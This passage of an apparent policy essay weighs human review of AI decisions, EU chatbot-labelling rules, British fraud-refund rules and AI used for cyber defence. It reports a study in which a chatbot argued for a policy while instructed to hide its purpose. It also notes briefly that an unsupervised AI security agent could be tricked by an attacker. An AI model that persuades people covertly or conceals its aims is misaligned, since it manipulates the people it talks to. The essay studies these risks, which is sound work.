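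| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

In nearly all the experiments, a person saw the AI's answer and made the final decision. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell when to distrust the AI, while people who are bad at it overrule the AI in the wrong cases. Explaining the AI's answer or stating its confidence made no significant difference.

Newer AI has not removed the loss. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), an update by the same team, estimates it at 0.35 standard deviations. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) found that people who worked with a language model scored 16 to 24 percentage points higher than they did alone. They gained even from an 8-billion-parameter Llama that scored below the typical person. But the older experiments also found that people did better with AI than alone, so this gain doesn't show that the loss has gone. In a second set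 of data, where the AI only gave advice, people gained nothing in the cases it got wrong, which are the cases an overseer is needed for.

People and AI systems can also judge a case separately and have their answers combined, so that neither can influence the other. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses in which mixed groups of doctors and AI models were more accurate than groups of either alone, because the two tend to make different mistakes. This method needs several opinions per case. A hospital may be able to afford that for a difficult diagnosis, but a benefits office probably can't for every claim.

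None of this counts against human review in a case like Michigan's, where the machine was much worse than an official. The finding is more worrying when programmers review code from a frontier agent that programs better than they do, because the reviewers' corrections may lower the average quality of the work. Those corrections may still be worthwhile if they prevent a rare disaster, which might barely affect an average accuracy score.

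### Saying that it is a machine

Since August 2, 2026, Article 50 of the EU AI Act has required companies that supply chatbots to make sure people know they are talking to AI, unless this is obvious. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, organisations must also label deepfakes and unreviewed AI-written text on matters of public interest. Suppliers must put machine-readable marks on what their systems generate. For systems already on the market in August, that duty began on December 2. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

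Telling people that they are talking to AI seems to do almost nothing to protect them from persuasion. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that argued for a policy. The chatbot ran on a strong recent model and was instructed to supply facts, the instruction that had worked best in the earlier British experiments.

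| What participants saw | Average shift towards the policy, on a 100-point scale |
|---|---|
| No label | 12.6 |
| A label saying the content was AI-generated | 13.1 |
| The same label, plus the chatbot's aim and instructions | 6.3 |

The label failed because people already knew they were talking to an AI chatbot. At least 98% in every group said so, and 29.5% of those who saw no label remembered seeing one. Labels do no better on written messages, where the author is less obvious. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), nearly all participants believed the label they saw, but the labels did not make the messages less persuasive.

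Revealing the chatbot's aim halved the effect and took only a few lines on the screen. None of the Act's rules for chatbots requires this disclosure, so for now it is a proposal. The participants also saw that the chatbot had instructions to hide its purpose, which may have annoyed them more than the purpose itself. The effect might fade as people get used to such notices, and a dishonest campaign could lie in them.

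Labels are more useful where people would otherwise mistake a machine for a person, as volunteers did when they spent a week messaging a program on WhatsApp. But scammers have the most reason to pose as someone else, and an EU fine will not deter gangs that use forced labour.

### Making banks pay for fraud

Since October 2024, British banks and other payment firms have had to reimburse most customers who are tricked into sending money to a scammer, up to £85,000 per claim. The firm that received the money pays half of the reimbursement. Before this, a bank that let a scammer open an account usually lost nothing when the scammer used it to take money from victims.

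Frontier Economics found that the value of such fraud was about 21% lower in the year after the rule began than in 2023, a reduction of £73 million a year. Victims also got back 65% of their losses, up from 54%. Firms' other costs, such as fraud prevention and handling claims, rose by between £44 million and £56 million a year, leaving a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million.

The rule applied to every firm at once, so there was no comparison group, and other causes may explain part of the fall. Fraud fell most at the firms where it had been worst, which suggests that the rule helped. The figures cover only frauds that victims reported within six months, which leaves out many investment and romance scams. Some swindlers may have moved to payments that the rule doesn't cover. Which?'s *How scam refund rules are reducing fraud* points out that the rule excludes card payments, international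 transfers and cryptocurrency transactions. The scam compounds collect most of their money in cryptocurrency.

Critics predicted that customers would become careless if they knew they would get their money back. The Payment Systems Regulator reports no evidence of this, but this is a weak test so far because only 24% of consumers knew about the reimbursement rule.

The rule works because it puts the cost on somebody who can prevent the fraud. A bank can see that an account opened last week is receiving transfers from 12 pensioners, each of whom thinks they are dealing with a trusted friend. The rule also applies whether the swindler used a language model, a cloned voice or a letter. A similar rule might have helped in Australia. If the government had owed automatic compensation to everyone it wrongly accused, it would have had more reason to check its debt notices, although the money would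 have come from taxpayers rather than ministers.

### AI on the side of the defence

Banks already use AI against fraud. The most common changes that British firms reported after 2023 were better monitoring of payments and customers, and greater use of tools from outside suppliers. One firm built new machine-learning models, began holding riskier payments and added clearer warnings, and says its losses were about 50% lower than it had forecast. The AI systems that banks use for this are mostly narrow learned systems that look for unusual movements of money. They don't have to recognise a lie, and a fraudster can't disguise those movements by writing better English.

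The computer scientist Boaz Barak argues in *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* that AI will help defenders of computer systems more than attackers. Software is insecure partly because companies would rather pay programmers to add features than to fix flaws, and cheap AI programming lets them fix flaws while giving up fewer features. Many break-ins also succeed because nobody installed an available update. A hospital or a city hall often can't afford full-time security staff, but it could afford an AI agent that installs updates and watches the network day and night. Barak therefore wants companies and governments to put as much effort into getting such tools to defenders as into keeping them from attackers.

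This is his estimate, and he expects that attackers may gain more at first because they adopt new tools sooner. Curl's experience supports both sides, because AI tools found real flaws but a few tired people had to sort them from the false alarms. Finding flaws now takes much less work than fixing them, and volunteer projects, unlike organisations with money, can't hire more people to fix them.

Barak's argument is also mainly about software, whereas most of the harm from weak systems comes from deceiving people. A free chatbot can tell a pensioner that a message looks like a scam, which is useful if he has nobody knowledgeable to ask. But he will only ask if he already suspects the message, and skilled scammers avoid raising suspicion. A filter that checks every message would not depend on his suspicion, though it would block some genuine messages.

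An AI security agent is probably much better than nothing for a small hospital. But the hospital needs the agent because it has no security staff, which also means it has nobody to notice when the agent stops working or an attacker tricks it. An outside body, such as the supplier or a public agency, would have to check the agent and would need a reason to keep checking after years without an incident.
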